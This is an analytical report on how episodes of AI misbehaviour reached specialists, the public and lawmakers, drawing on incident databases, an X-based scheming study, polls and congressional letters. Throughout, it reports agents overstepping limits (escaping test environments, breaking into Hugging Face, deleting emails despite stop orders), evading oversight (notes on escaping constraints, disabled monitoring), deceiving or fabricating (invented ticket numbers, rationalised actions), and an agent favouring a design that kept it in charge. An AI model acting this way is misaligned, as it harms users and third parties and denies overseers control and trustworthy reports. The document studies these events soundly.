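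Few people seem to read the editors directly, judging by the one figure available. McGregor (2023), in *Why ChatBots Go Rogue and AI Risk Checklists*, told the database's mailing group in March about a new blog post answering the "alarmism" over Bing, and the message has had 35 views. The database reaches a wider audience through journalists. Fox News drew on it in 2023 for an article about the growing number of AI incidents. An expert in the article warned that "the biggest AI incident threat we are facing right now is complacency", since people might get used to each new incident.

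### Newsletters, blogs and LessWrong

Newsletter writers spend much of their time reading what AI companies publish. Zvi Mowshowitz writes long commentaries, often in several parts, on the safety documents companies release with new models. Jack Clark's Import AI summarizes research papers, and Shakeel Hashim's Transformer covers AI policy and the companies. Clark is also an industry insider, as a co-founder of Anthropic. These writers can find a disturbing test result deep in a document that few reporters will finish, but only if the company disclosed it.

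Simon Willison's blog is more like a diary. Willison has tagged 29 posts "bing", 13 of them from the 18 days after February 9, 2023. Many are a quotation or a link with a few sentences of comment. One links to the support-forum complaint of November 2022. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, and in July 2025 Willison added a link to an archived copy. Newspapers rarely maintain old stories this way, and evidence of an early episode can disappear when nobody replaces dead links.

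Willison's coverage of Bing dropped off as quickly as the newspapers' did. Only six of the posts date from 2024 or 2025, and two of those look back at the events of 2023. Bloggers write about what interests them, so a personal blog is a poor guide to whether a type of misbehavior has become rarer.

People on LessWrong argue about the causes of AI misbehavior. In February 2023 the writer Gwern Branwen speculated there that Microsoft had released Bing's model without the safety training that went into ChatGPT, and Willison passed the idea on to his readers. *Agents and AI Security* (2026), a newsletter issue from MINT Research, describes a similar exchange in the summer of 2026. In July, Anthropic had published an account of cases in which its models overstepped during evaluations. In one evaluation, Claude was told that it had no internet access when it was connected to the live internet,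 and its fictional target had the same name as a real website.

Anthropic disclosed the episode, and Tim Hua objected to its account on LessWrong the day it appeared. Hua argued that all three models involved had rationalized their actions. He cited research by FAR AI, a safety research group, which found that training a model to cheat for rewards can stop it from internally representing the cheating as deception, so it might deceive without showing any internal sign of it. Hua therefore wanted Anthropic to test versions of the models saved during training and inspect their internal states before deciding what they had believed. In August, Anthropic listed a related question as unanswered.

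### Turning posts on X into data

People who catch an AI agent misbehaving often post a screenshot on X. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) turned such posts into a data set in *Scheming in the wild*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They define scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that differ from what its developers or users intend. They also count "scheming-related" behavior, such as openly ignoring an instruction, because it could be a precursor to scheming.

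The researchers searched for posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded about 95 percent of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the strength of the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored 5 or more. After merging duplicates, the researchers counted 698 separate incidents.

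Claude gave 516 of the 698 incidents a score of 5, barely enough to qualify. A 5 means that the post has clear evidence of odd behavior, but the evidence is partial, the behavior is minor or the source is open to doubt. Only 30 incidents scored 7 or more. The highest score, 8, went to one incident, in which an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

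The posts are hard to verify. People can fake screenshots, though not shared chat links, and screenshots are often the only evidence of what an agent did outside a chat window. Users may also exaggerate, or mistake an ordinary error for deceit. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt, and compared its scores on 52 posts with those of two human reviewers. Agreement was 0.77 between the model and the reviewers' consensus and 0.70 between the two reviewers, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model therefore judges posts much as the researchers do, but the comparison doesn't test whether either would recognize a good forgery.

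Another weak point is that in several of the researchers' examples, the main evidence is an AI system's "admission" when a user confronted it. One agent conceded that it had recommended a design because that design kept it in charge. Chatbots readily produce such admissions, whether or not they are accurate, which is why The Verge warned readers about the PocketOS agent's account of itself.

The number of incidents grew 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over that period, posts that passed the first screening grew 1.7-fold and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction grew 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI can't explain the whole increase. Wider use of agents or better documentation might, and neither can be ruled out because nobody knows how many conversations passed without incident.

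Later figures suggest the rise was uneven. The think tank, which now runs the collection as the Loss of Control Observatory, recorded over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's figure, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). That is close to the 319 of February and March. If the method stayed the same, the monthly count must have fallen by nearly half by June before it recovered.

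Eastern Eye (2026), a British newspaper for Asian readers, reported that the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents so far in 2026, most of them posted by software developers about their own work. A nurse or a teacher who sees something similar may not recognize it or think to post it on X.

General outlets reported the study's collection of nearly 700 cases as a statistic, so their readers learned the total and perhaps two or three examples. Few of the cases would have made a news story on their own. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single AIM entry that covers all of them.

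### Outside evaluators, and how few people are involved

Organizations that specialize in testing AI models keep a smaller and stricter record. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide its actions). Both are present in 25 cases.

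Evaluators also report misbehavior in their own tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reviewed 122 test runs and found 10 in which agents had gone beyond the limits of the test. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Most came from one agent's sustained activity between July 25 and 28, 2026. Depending on the definition, these could count as 19 incidents, 10, or little more than one, and a newspaper would probably treat them as one.

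These records are less independent than they look, because they share people, funding and source material. The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests and also funds the observatory that collects posts from X. METR investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and plans to review Anthropic's cases. Simon Mylius, a co-author of the X study, had written for the AIID blog in 2025 about classifying its incidents automatically. The AIID also draws on AIAAIC's incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to sort the AIID's reports, so it also lacks any incident the AIID's editors miss.

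### Did specialists follow the same kinds of events?

The AIID's editors wrote roundups throughout the period, which allows a rough comparison over time. The table sorts the titles in the February and March 2023 roundups and two later ones by Atherton. It leaves out scams, deepfakes, invented legal citations, self-driving cars and plain factual errors. Sorting titles into rows takes judgment, so small differences mean little.

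| Type of event | February and March 2023 (29 incidents named) | August to October 2025 (101 incidents) | May to July 2026 (148 incidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot outbursts | 3: Bing's invented emotions, Bing's threats, a transphobic scene in an AI-generated sitcom | 2: Grok's threats against a Minnesota attorney, Gemini's loops of self-criticism | None |
| Behavior in tests | 1: GPT-4 posing as a blind person so that a human would solve a CAPTCHA | None | 2: the Hugging Face break-in, Claude Mythos Preview posting details of its escape on public websites |
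| Agent accidents in ordinary use | None | 1: Google's Gemini coding tool deleting files | 2: a Meta agent's advice exposing sensitive data, the attempted deletion of Summer Yue's emails |
| Harm to users in conversation | 2: both involving the companion app Replika | About 10, including several deaths | About 6, including a suicide |

Chatbot outbursts, which began the debate in 2023, are absent from the 2026 batch. By 2025 the largest group was harm to users, mostly alleged in lawsuits or by families. Agents barely appear before 2025 because few people were using them. Laboratory tests appear at both ends of the period. The GPT-4 result, which entered the database in March 2023, came from the outside evaluation team that later became METR.

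Misbehavior's share of the roundups also fell, from 6 of 29 incidents in 2023 to 13 of 101 in 2025 and about 10 of 148 in 2026. Scams and political influence operations make up much of the rest, with 52 incidents in the 2026 batch. The 2023 figure is the least reliable because the February roundup described only 12 of its 26 incidents, perhaps the most striking ones. Still, the share fell even though the editors are committed to the subject, which suggests that a similar fall in the press need not mean that journalists lost interest.

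The editors knew that sensational incidents attract more coverage. In August 2025 Atherton called news coverage "a distorting lens" and contrasted the sustained attention to Grok's antisemitic posts with the sparse scrutiny of deepfake campaigns in Burkina Faso and of North Korean workers who used AI to get jobs under false identities. Atherton thus thought the press paid too much attention to one chatbot's posts in 2025, whereas the migration claim holds that such stories were disappearing from the press.

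### What the press never covered

The AI Incident Database (AIID) does not depend entirely on news reports. Of five reports on its home page in mid-November 2026, one came from a news agency. The other four came from organizations describing incidents that had affected them or happened under their supervision. These organizations included a New York medical school and a Japanese city whose self-driving bus had hit a wall. Five reports are a tiny sample, but they show that editors can record an incident without a journalist's help if somebody involved publishes an account.

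Posts on X can supply more episodes than the AIID, and supply them earlier. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AIID had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they collected. One of their examples, an agent that deleted hundreds of emails and ignored repeated orders to stop, appears to be the Summer Yue case of February 2026. Their collection closed on March 12, and the AIID added the case in May at the earliest, at least seven weeks later.

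One of the five reports from November is the best candidate for an episode that specialists recorded and general outlets missed. In late October, Trajectory Labs, a company that builds safety tests, was evaluating AI agents when they attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's account describes three events, the first of which happened without its approval or any notice from Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved. Like the Hugging Face break-in, the episode had an outside victim, but no famous company admitted fault. If it takes both to attract general outlets, this case should have drawn little coverage.

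It is unconfirmed whether newspapers ignored the story, and the AIID's use of Epoch AI's own account does not show that they did. Confirming this would require searching a licensed news archive and broadcast transcripts from late October onward, both for the two organizations' names and for plain descriptions of the episode, since a general report might omit the names. Until someone does this, the case is only a plausible example of a missed episode. The claim that the attack on Mexican government agencies was "wildly under-reported" needs the same kind of check.

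Hundreds of the incidents from X probably never reached a general outlet. In one, Grok spent months inventing ticket numbers and review queues for a user's proposed edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. The lack of coverage is even harder to confirm for these incidents because the researchers removed the posters' names, and such cases seldom have a company statement or a place name to search for.

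Nobody built a comparable collection from X in 2023, so these incidents can't show that coverage has declined. A user's screenshot of a misbehaving chatbot usually went uncounted in 2023, but in 2026 it can be counted among the 1,600 incidents in a published total. This growth fits the explanation that specialist records have added to existing coverage.

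## What the public saw: surveys and focus groups

An episode can appear in a specialist record without the public ever hearing of it. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times since 2023, but most of their questions are about how much people have heard about AI in general or how much it worries them. The answers don't show whether people have heard about AI misbehavior. A nurse may hear about AI every day from colleagues, advertisements and a child's homework without learning that a chatbot threatened its users. Someone else may fear AI because of jobs or a film without having read a single report of misbehavior. To find out what people have heard, pollsters would need to ask about particular episodes, which they rarely do.

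### A poll that asked about Bing

One exception is a poll from March 15 and 16, 2023, a month after Kevin Roose's column. The polling company Morning Consult gave 597 people a list of users' experiences with Bing's chatbot and asked which they had "seen, read or heard" about. NetChoice (2023), a trade association of technology companies, sponsored the poll and published the results. A quarter of respondents selected "strange or creepy responses", and 30 percent selected the chatbot's multiple "personalities". More respondents had heard about faster responses (53 percent) and a positive search experience (52 percent).

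Respondents could select both unflattering items, so between 30 and 55 percent had heard of at least one. That is low for a sample of 351 IT decision makers, 150 business decision makers and 96 IT professionals, who should have known more about a new Microsoft product than the public did. The published table also gives 2 percent for business decision makers on the "strange or creepy" item. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the overall figure of 25 percent requires about 21 percent for that group.

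Much of the public probably missed the story of Bing's chatbot declaring its love for a columnist, although many people who follow AI remember it as one that everybody knew. Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023), which appeared three weeks after the column, reported that half of American adults had seen, read or heard at least something about AI chatbots. The other half can hardly have known about the Bing incident. In October 2023, AP-NORC (2023), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 1,017 adults how much they had heard about AI chatbots or tools. Twenty-two percent had heard nothing and another 32 percent only a little.

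No comparable survey question has turned up about ChatGPT's flattery, Claude's blackmail test, Grok's antisemitic posts or the Hugging Face break-in, although a long questionnaire may contain one. Name recognition gives a rough idea of the limits of public awareness. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90 percent of 1,690 adults had heard of ChatGPT, but only 51 percent had heard of Claude and 51 percent of Grok. A Caltech survey of registered voters found that 74 percent knew of OpenAI, compared with at least 92 percent for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. A headline about Claude would therefore have meant little to about half the country, though some of those people might still remember the blackmail.

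Brand surveys offer a more indirect hint. In Britain, YouGov gave Grok a general impression score of -22.4, compared with an average of -1.2 for AI brands, and linked the gap to bad headlines about deepfakes, allegations of racist and antisemitic content, and military use. People must have heard something to dislike Grok so much more than its rivals, but the score doesn't show how much of that dislike came from the antisemitic posts, the other stories or opinions of Elon Musk.

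A better survey would describe an episode in a plain sentence, ask whether the respondent had heard of it before that day, and ask the same about an invented episode, because some people say yes to anything on a list. If *o* is the share who say they have heard of the real episode and *f* the share who say so about the invented one, a reasonable estimate of true exposure is (*o* − *f*) / (1 − *f*). If 35 percent claim to know the real episode and 10 percent the invented one, the estimate is about 28 percent. The Bing poll had no invented item, so its figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

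### The focus groups of summer 2026

The most direct evidence about a recent episode comes from focus groups that were not intended to measure exposure. Engagious, a company that tests how audiences respond to messages, ran the groups on AI risk with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, 2026.

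In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round, the extent of the break-in at Hugging Face had become clearer, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's models had left their test environment, hacked other companies and deceived people. Risks that had seemed like conjecture to participants now seemed real. Several compared the story to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

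Most participants had not heard about Hugging Face before their session, and many were horrified. The second round took place three to just over four weeks after OpenAI's widely reported admission.

Small focus groups can't produce a reliable percentage. Engagious did not publish the number of participants, but if there were 40 and 25 of them had not heard of the break-in, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, even for a random sample of Americans. Focus group recruits are not a random sample, and these groups also left out anyone in the political middle. The wording adds some doubt, because a person could have seen a headline about an OpenAI model going rogue without remembering the name of the company it attacked.

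The focus groups are better evidence that participants didn't know about the break-in than that hearing about it persuaded them. The groups were meant to find arguments for safety rules, and Engagious made other changes to the script between rounds. The second version admitted that the subject sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had fallen flat, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Either change might have made the audience more receptive, and no group heard the new script without the break-in. The participants' ignorance of the story was incidental to what Engagious wanted to learn, and it is hard to see how the script could have caused it.

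General outlets covered the break-in heavily, but if the participants were at all typical, much of the public still missed it. Public ignorance of an episode in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that newspapers ignored it, although the migration claim links the two.

Participants in the first round supported six policy proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so they did not need to know of any episode to want rules. Hearing about the break-in seems instead to have changed whether they believed in the danger. Hearing a prepared account in a quiet room is also very different from scrolling past a headline on a phone.

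### How much people have heard about AI

Awareness of AI in general has grown. In the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025), the share of Americans who had heard a lot or a great deal about AI rose from 36 percent in November 2024 to 44 percent in July 2025. The share who had heard nothing more than doubled over the same period, to 7 percent, so a small group may have been tuning the subject out.

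A year later, the figure was about the same. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026. About 43 percent had heard, read or seen a lot or a great deal about AI, compared with 45 percent in the center's February and March survey. Including those who had heard a moderate amount, the summer total was 76 percent, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two organizations used different samples and wording, so the match is only suggestive, but general awareness seems to have leveled off. The interviews ended two days before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, so the survey couldn't measure any effect of that news.

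| Group (Annenberg, June–July 2026) | Heard at least a moderate amount about AI | Expect AI's impact on the U.S. to be negative |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 76% | 39% |
| Democrats | 81% | 41% |
| Independents | 76% | 46% |
| Republicans | 72% | 36% |
| No AI use in the past month | 53% | 54% |
| Light users | 76% | 40% |
| Heavy users | 91% | 29% |
| Ages 18–29 | 89% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 69% | 30% |

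Awareness of AI varies modestly by political party and much more by whether people use AI. Among people who had not used it in the past month, 19 percent had heard nothing about it. Respondents who say they have heard about AI are probably counting some of their own experience with it, which is another reason not to treat their answers as a measure of news exposure.

The table also shows that a group's level of worry doesn't reliably indicate how much it has heard about AI. Heavy users have heard the most and expect the least harm, while people who don't use AI have heard the least and expect the most. But young adults have heard more than older adults and are also more pessimistic.

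Self-reports of this kind are also unsteady. Annenberg asked the same people the question in both surveys, about four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers was 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone's answers stayed the same relative to everyone else's. Confidence is a poor guide to knowledge as well. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, 82 percent of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but when they judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 49 percent right, close to the result of random guessing. Adults as a whole got 48 percent.

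### Worry before and after the break-in

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were uneasy about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

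Some of these numbers were just as high before the break-in. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, 65 percent said AI was advancing too quickly. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the survey's spring edition. In the September edition it was 53 percent, so the summer's biggest misbehavior story had no visible effect on that figure.

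The series may have stayed flat because most people had not heard of the break-in, as the focus groups suggest, or because those who had were already worried. The question is also about daily life, which a hacked technology company does not obviously affect. Not every series was flat. YouGov's September article *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a poll in which 53 percent of Democrats thought the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

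Opinions on AI can change quickly when an issue reaches people. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to building new data centers nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a change within sampling error. Data centers cause local disputes over land, power and water, and people can hear about them from a neighbor or a yard sign. They can't learn about an AI escaping from a test environment that way.

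Most worried people may be thinking of human misuse of AI rather than misbehavior by AI itself. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent said people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent said autonomous AI agents doing so, the only option that resembles a misbehavior episode. In the Rutgers survey, 30 percent of respondents described themselves as angry about AI, up from 19 percent in late 2024, and half said they were worried. None of these questions was about what people had seen.

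### Gallup's dip and return

Of all the opinion series, Gallup's comes closest to the pattern that would follow from the migration claim. Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans every year whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40 percent said it did in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. The share was high in the year of the Bing column, lower when misbehavior stories had supposedly moved to newsletters and forums, and high again in the year of the break-in.

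The fit is real but loose, because the question asks for an overall verdict on AI, which many things influence. Concern about jobs is an obvious one. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73 percent to 79 percent between 2025 and 2026, and trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent. Either change could account for part of the rebound without any news of a misbehaving model. Familiarity may explain part of the earlier fall. The Pew Research Center (2026) reports that about half of American adults now use chatbots, up substantially from the summer of 2024. People who try one and find it merely useful, or wrong only about minor things, may well become calmer.

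Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share who said AI does more harm than good was 30 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. This share rose between 2023 and 2025 while the share among all adults fell, so the overall decline came entirely from people aged 30 and older. If about a fifth of adults are under 30, the share among older adults must have fallen from roughly 42 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2025, then risen to 37 percent in 2026.

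The migration claim is a reasonable explanation for the Gallup figures. Young adults get far more of their news from social media, so if stories moved from newspapers and television to X and other platforms, younger people would have kept seeing them while older people stopped. But young people also had other reasons to sour on AI, as students and as people looking for a first job, and Gallup did not ask what anyone had read.

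Other surveys give mixed evidence about which way opinion was moving in 2025. In the University of South Carolina tracker, the share who thought AI's effect on society was mostly negative rose from 22 percent in November 2024 to 28 percent in July 2025. Over the same period, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life fell from 33 to 26 percent. A researcher could therefore support different theories about the press depending on which question they chose.

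The break-in also can't have started the rebound, because Quinnipiac had already recorded its 11-point rise by March 2026. The supposed cause is in doubt, because reports of AI incidents multiplied between 2023 and 2025. Gallup's dip could reflect each report getting less prominence, but it could equally reflect the novelty of chatbots wearing off.

To establish a link between what people had heard and how worried they were, researchers would have to ask the same people about both more than once. Annenberg could do this, because it interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. Adding a few questions about named episodes to a later wave would show whether people who had newly learned of the break-in became more worried than those who had not. It would still be too late to learn which episodes people had heard of in 2025.

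### What a front page reaches

A newspaper's front page used to show readers which stories editors thought mattered, including readers who had bought the paper for the football results. Someone who follows a link from a social media post sees one article, but not where the editors placed it. People still come across news by chance, but increasingly they do so in a feed, where software chooses the stories for each user separately.

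Relatively few Americans still read a newspaper. In the South Carolina tracker, 4 percent of respondents preferred print for news, while 37 percent preferred television, 27 percent social media and 16 percent news websites or apps. In Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), 30 percent of 1,519 adults had read a newspaper in the past month, and 59 percent had asked an AI chatbot a question. Ninety percent had watched television, though the survey did not measure how many had watched the news.

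In the tracker, more than half of people aged 18 to 24 preferred social media for news, while about 60 percent of those 65 and over preferred television. Stories on the evening bulletin and on TikTok therefore reach different audiences, and an episode of AI misbehavior has to appear on both to become known across age groups.

Television news is also losing regular viewers. The share of Americans who frequently use local television news fell from 44 percent in 2020 to 38 percent in 2024 and 34 percent in 2026, according to AP-NORC (2026). The Reuters Institute's 48-country survey also found a decline in television news use. Some of the decline is deliberate avoidance. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found in a summer poll of 1,036 people that nearly two-thirds of adults had tuned out political news because of fatigue or overload. Viewers who switch off the news to avoid politics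 also miss any reports of AI misbehavior in the same program.

These losses are large over a decade but modest over the two or three years that the migration claim covers. A local station that gave an AI story the same airtime in 2026 as in 2024 would have lost about a tenth of its frequent viewers. That would reduce exposure slightly, but it is far too small a loss to explain why most of a focus group had never heard of the break-in. Competition from other news, including other AI news, is probably the larger obstacle.

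A front page still has indirect influence because other outlets follow it, as they followed Roose's column. This influence is hard to detect in a survey, because a person who hears the story on the radio two days later doesn't know where it started. A newspaper's readership is therefore a minimum for the reach of its biggest stories and indicates little about the reach of the rest.

Specialist channels reach far fewer people. When the South Carolina researchers asked which platforms people had used for news in the past week, 52 percent named YouTube, 51 percent Facebook and 44 percent news websites. X was named by 23 percent, Reddit by 13 percent and blogs or online forums by 9 percent. The figure for X includes anyone who got any news there that week. When the Pew Research Center asked who regularly gets news on X, the figure was 12 percent, which Pew cited in *CEO of X steps down; platform’s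 AI chatbot posts antisemitic messages* (2025), a newsletter sent the week Grok posted the messages. Most Americans could have learned of the posts only through other outlets.

If misbehavior stories did move to blogs and forums in 2025, they moved to places where about one American in eleven had looked for news in the past week. That share fell 5 percentage points in eight months, the largest drop for any platform in the tracker. The question did not list email newsletters, which carry much of the specialist writing about AI, so the readership of AI newsletters may have grown over the same period. Even so, it would have to grow enormously before a newsletter-only story could reach as many people as a short item on local television.

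## What reached policymakers, and by what route

Members of Congress are more likely than focus group participants to hear about AI misbehavior, because companies, advocates and researchers seek them out. If general news outlets did cover it less, the public could become less informed while lawmakers kept up, but under the migration claim both would become less informed.

Letters, hearings and bills are better evidence of what reached policymakers than a survey of what legislators and their staff read, because they have dates and often footnotes. A footnote shows that an office knew of an episode, but not how its staff first heard of it, since an aide who learned of it from a newsletter may prefer to cite a newspaper. An office that never mentions an episode may still have known about it. No reading survey that asks about AI incidents has turned up, and one would help only a little, because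 someone who reads Politico every morning may still hear of a particular chatbot failure from a lobbyist.

### What lawmakers were doing before the break-in

In August 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into Meta over chatbots that had engaged children in "romantic" and "sensual" exchanges. Sun Times News' *Hawley launches investigation into Meta* gave "new disturbing reporting" as the trigger, so press coverage preceded the investigation. By September 18 Hawley was also demanding documents from other technology companies, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). The case fits the definition of misbehavior only loosely, because Hawley also wanted to know whether Meta had misled the public about its safeguards, and therefore how far it had meant to prevent such conversations.

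Later that month Hawley took up a subject closer to the concerns of AI safety forums. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would require developers of advanced systems to submit them for testing before release, including tests for loss of control, meaning an AI system escaping its makers' direction. MacKenzie added in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that the Department of Energy would gather data to guide further rules. The senators introduced the bill almost ten months before general outlets reported a famous case of loss of control involving OpenAI's agents.

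Two other proposals came before OpenAI's admission of July 21, 2026, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, as Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had already proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing. These proposals show that some lawmakers were worried about the risk, though not necessarily because of a particular episode.

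The documents from 2025 are too few to say whether lawmakers noticed that year's other episodes, Grok's antisemitic posts and Claude's blackmail test. Finding out would require searching letters and hearing transcripts for mentions of them. For 2023, the obvious place to look for mentions of Bing is the May Senate hearing where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified.

### July and August 2026: letters built on news reports

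On July 23, within two days of OpenAI's admission, a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (*Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026) reported the monitoring for Fox Business the same day. The briefing could have come from Kratsios's staff, a security agency or OpenAI. Warner's route is clearer, because he said he had spoken with OpenAI employees after the announcement, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

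Also on July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, presented the Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous model, and would require companies to report incidents. Politico (2026), which saw the text before other outlets, reported that it would apply to companies with at least $500 million in revenue from AI. When reporters in the Oval Office asked President Trump about AI the following week, he said "I don't want to restrict", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He’s Looking at AI Controls*.

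The first formal letter from Congress found so far is dated July 31. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked Altman for a briefing. Their footnotes cite OpenAI's statement and articles in Reuters, WIRED and Business Insider (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They cited Business Insider on how safety filters can hinder network defenders, as the filters had hindered Hugging Face.

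Fifteen state attorneys general said in an August 3 letter that they had "recently become aware" of the incident and based their account on "public reporting" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They linked to Reuters, the BBC, Tom's Hardware and the two companies. Much of the most damaging material came from a July 24 Reuters investigation. Citing in part four people familiar with OpenAI's practices, Reuters reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. It also reported that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve records on all of this and stop such tests until it could show that it controlled them.

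Reuters therefore added to what specialists already knew. Its reporters got people to describe events that OpenAI had not announced, and state law officers used the descriptions as grounds for a legal demand. If general outlets covered AI misbehavior less, lawmakers would lose some of the facts as well as the publicity.

On August 10, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House members sent OpenAI 23 questions. The letter, published by the Office of Representative Greg Casar (2026), cites Politico, Axios and the companies' posts in footnotes, and two of the questions rely on Reuters. Another question quotes Altman from the podcast *Invest Like the Best*. In another, the signatories wrote that OpenAI had released a model in February 2026 without safeguards prescribed by its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, and asked what it was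 doing to comply. They gave no source for the claim. Whoever wrote the question seems to have studied the rulebook or had help from someone who had.

Advocates also called for action. On July 31 the consumer group Public Citizen published an open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Ten days later Casar's group called for a full investigation, but nothing in its letter shows that the advocates had prompted it.

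### September 2026: letters built on investigations

OpenAI published a detailed report on the break-in on August 26, and the evaluation group METR published its own findings the same day. When Casar (2026) wrote again on September 2, his footnotes this time cited no newspapers, only METR, OpenAI's posts and a talk the company had given at Black Hat, a security conference. Casar now knew that agents had first got past OpenAI's internet controls on May 26 and that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5. He also knew that the outside investigators had been allowed to study only the period from June 26 to July 13, although agents had been using message boards since May.

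Blumenthal's letter of September 9 (Blumenthal, 2026) relied more on specialist sources. One of its six footnotes cites The New York Times. The others cite METR's report, a site where researchers had published their findings about a German website, a Hacker News discussion and two posts on X. According to the researchers, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts on the German site, which its owners had abandoned. Blumenthal cited a post on X even for OpenAI's own disclosure that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable" than its predecessors.

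*Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), an announcement from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, opens by crediting The New York Times with the revelations. Anyone who read only the announcement would conclude that the newspaper had alerted the senator, but the footnotes suggest that his staff had read much more widely or were advised by someone who had. The Times probably still mattered, since its article was the source for the complaint that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit.

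Hawley's letter to Altman bears the same date. It announced an investigation "in light of new, disturbing evidence" and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions. The evidence came mainly from investigators, especially OpenAI's own, and Hawley wrote that he was responding to the findings of the company's internal investigation (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). He called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting that agents had gone wrong, which the company had itself described, and complained that it had "redacted many important details". The security site CyberScoop reported that Hawley also drew on METR's report and said OpenAI had given the auditors too little access (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

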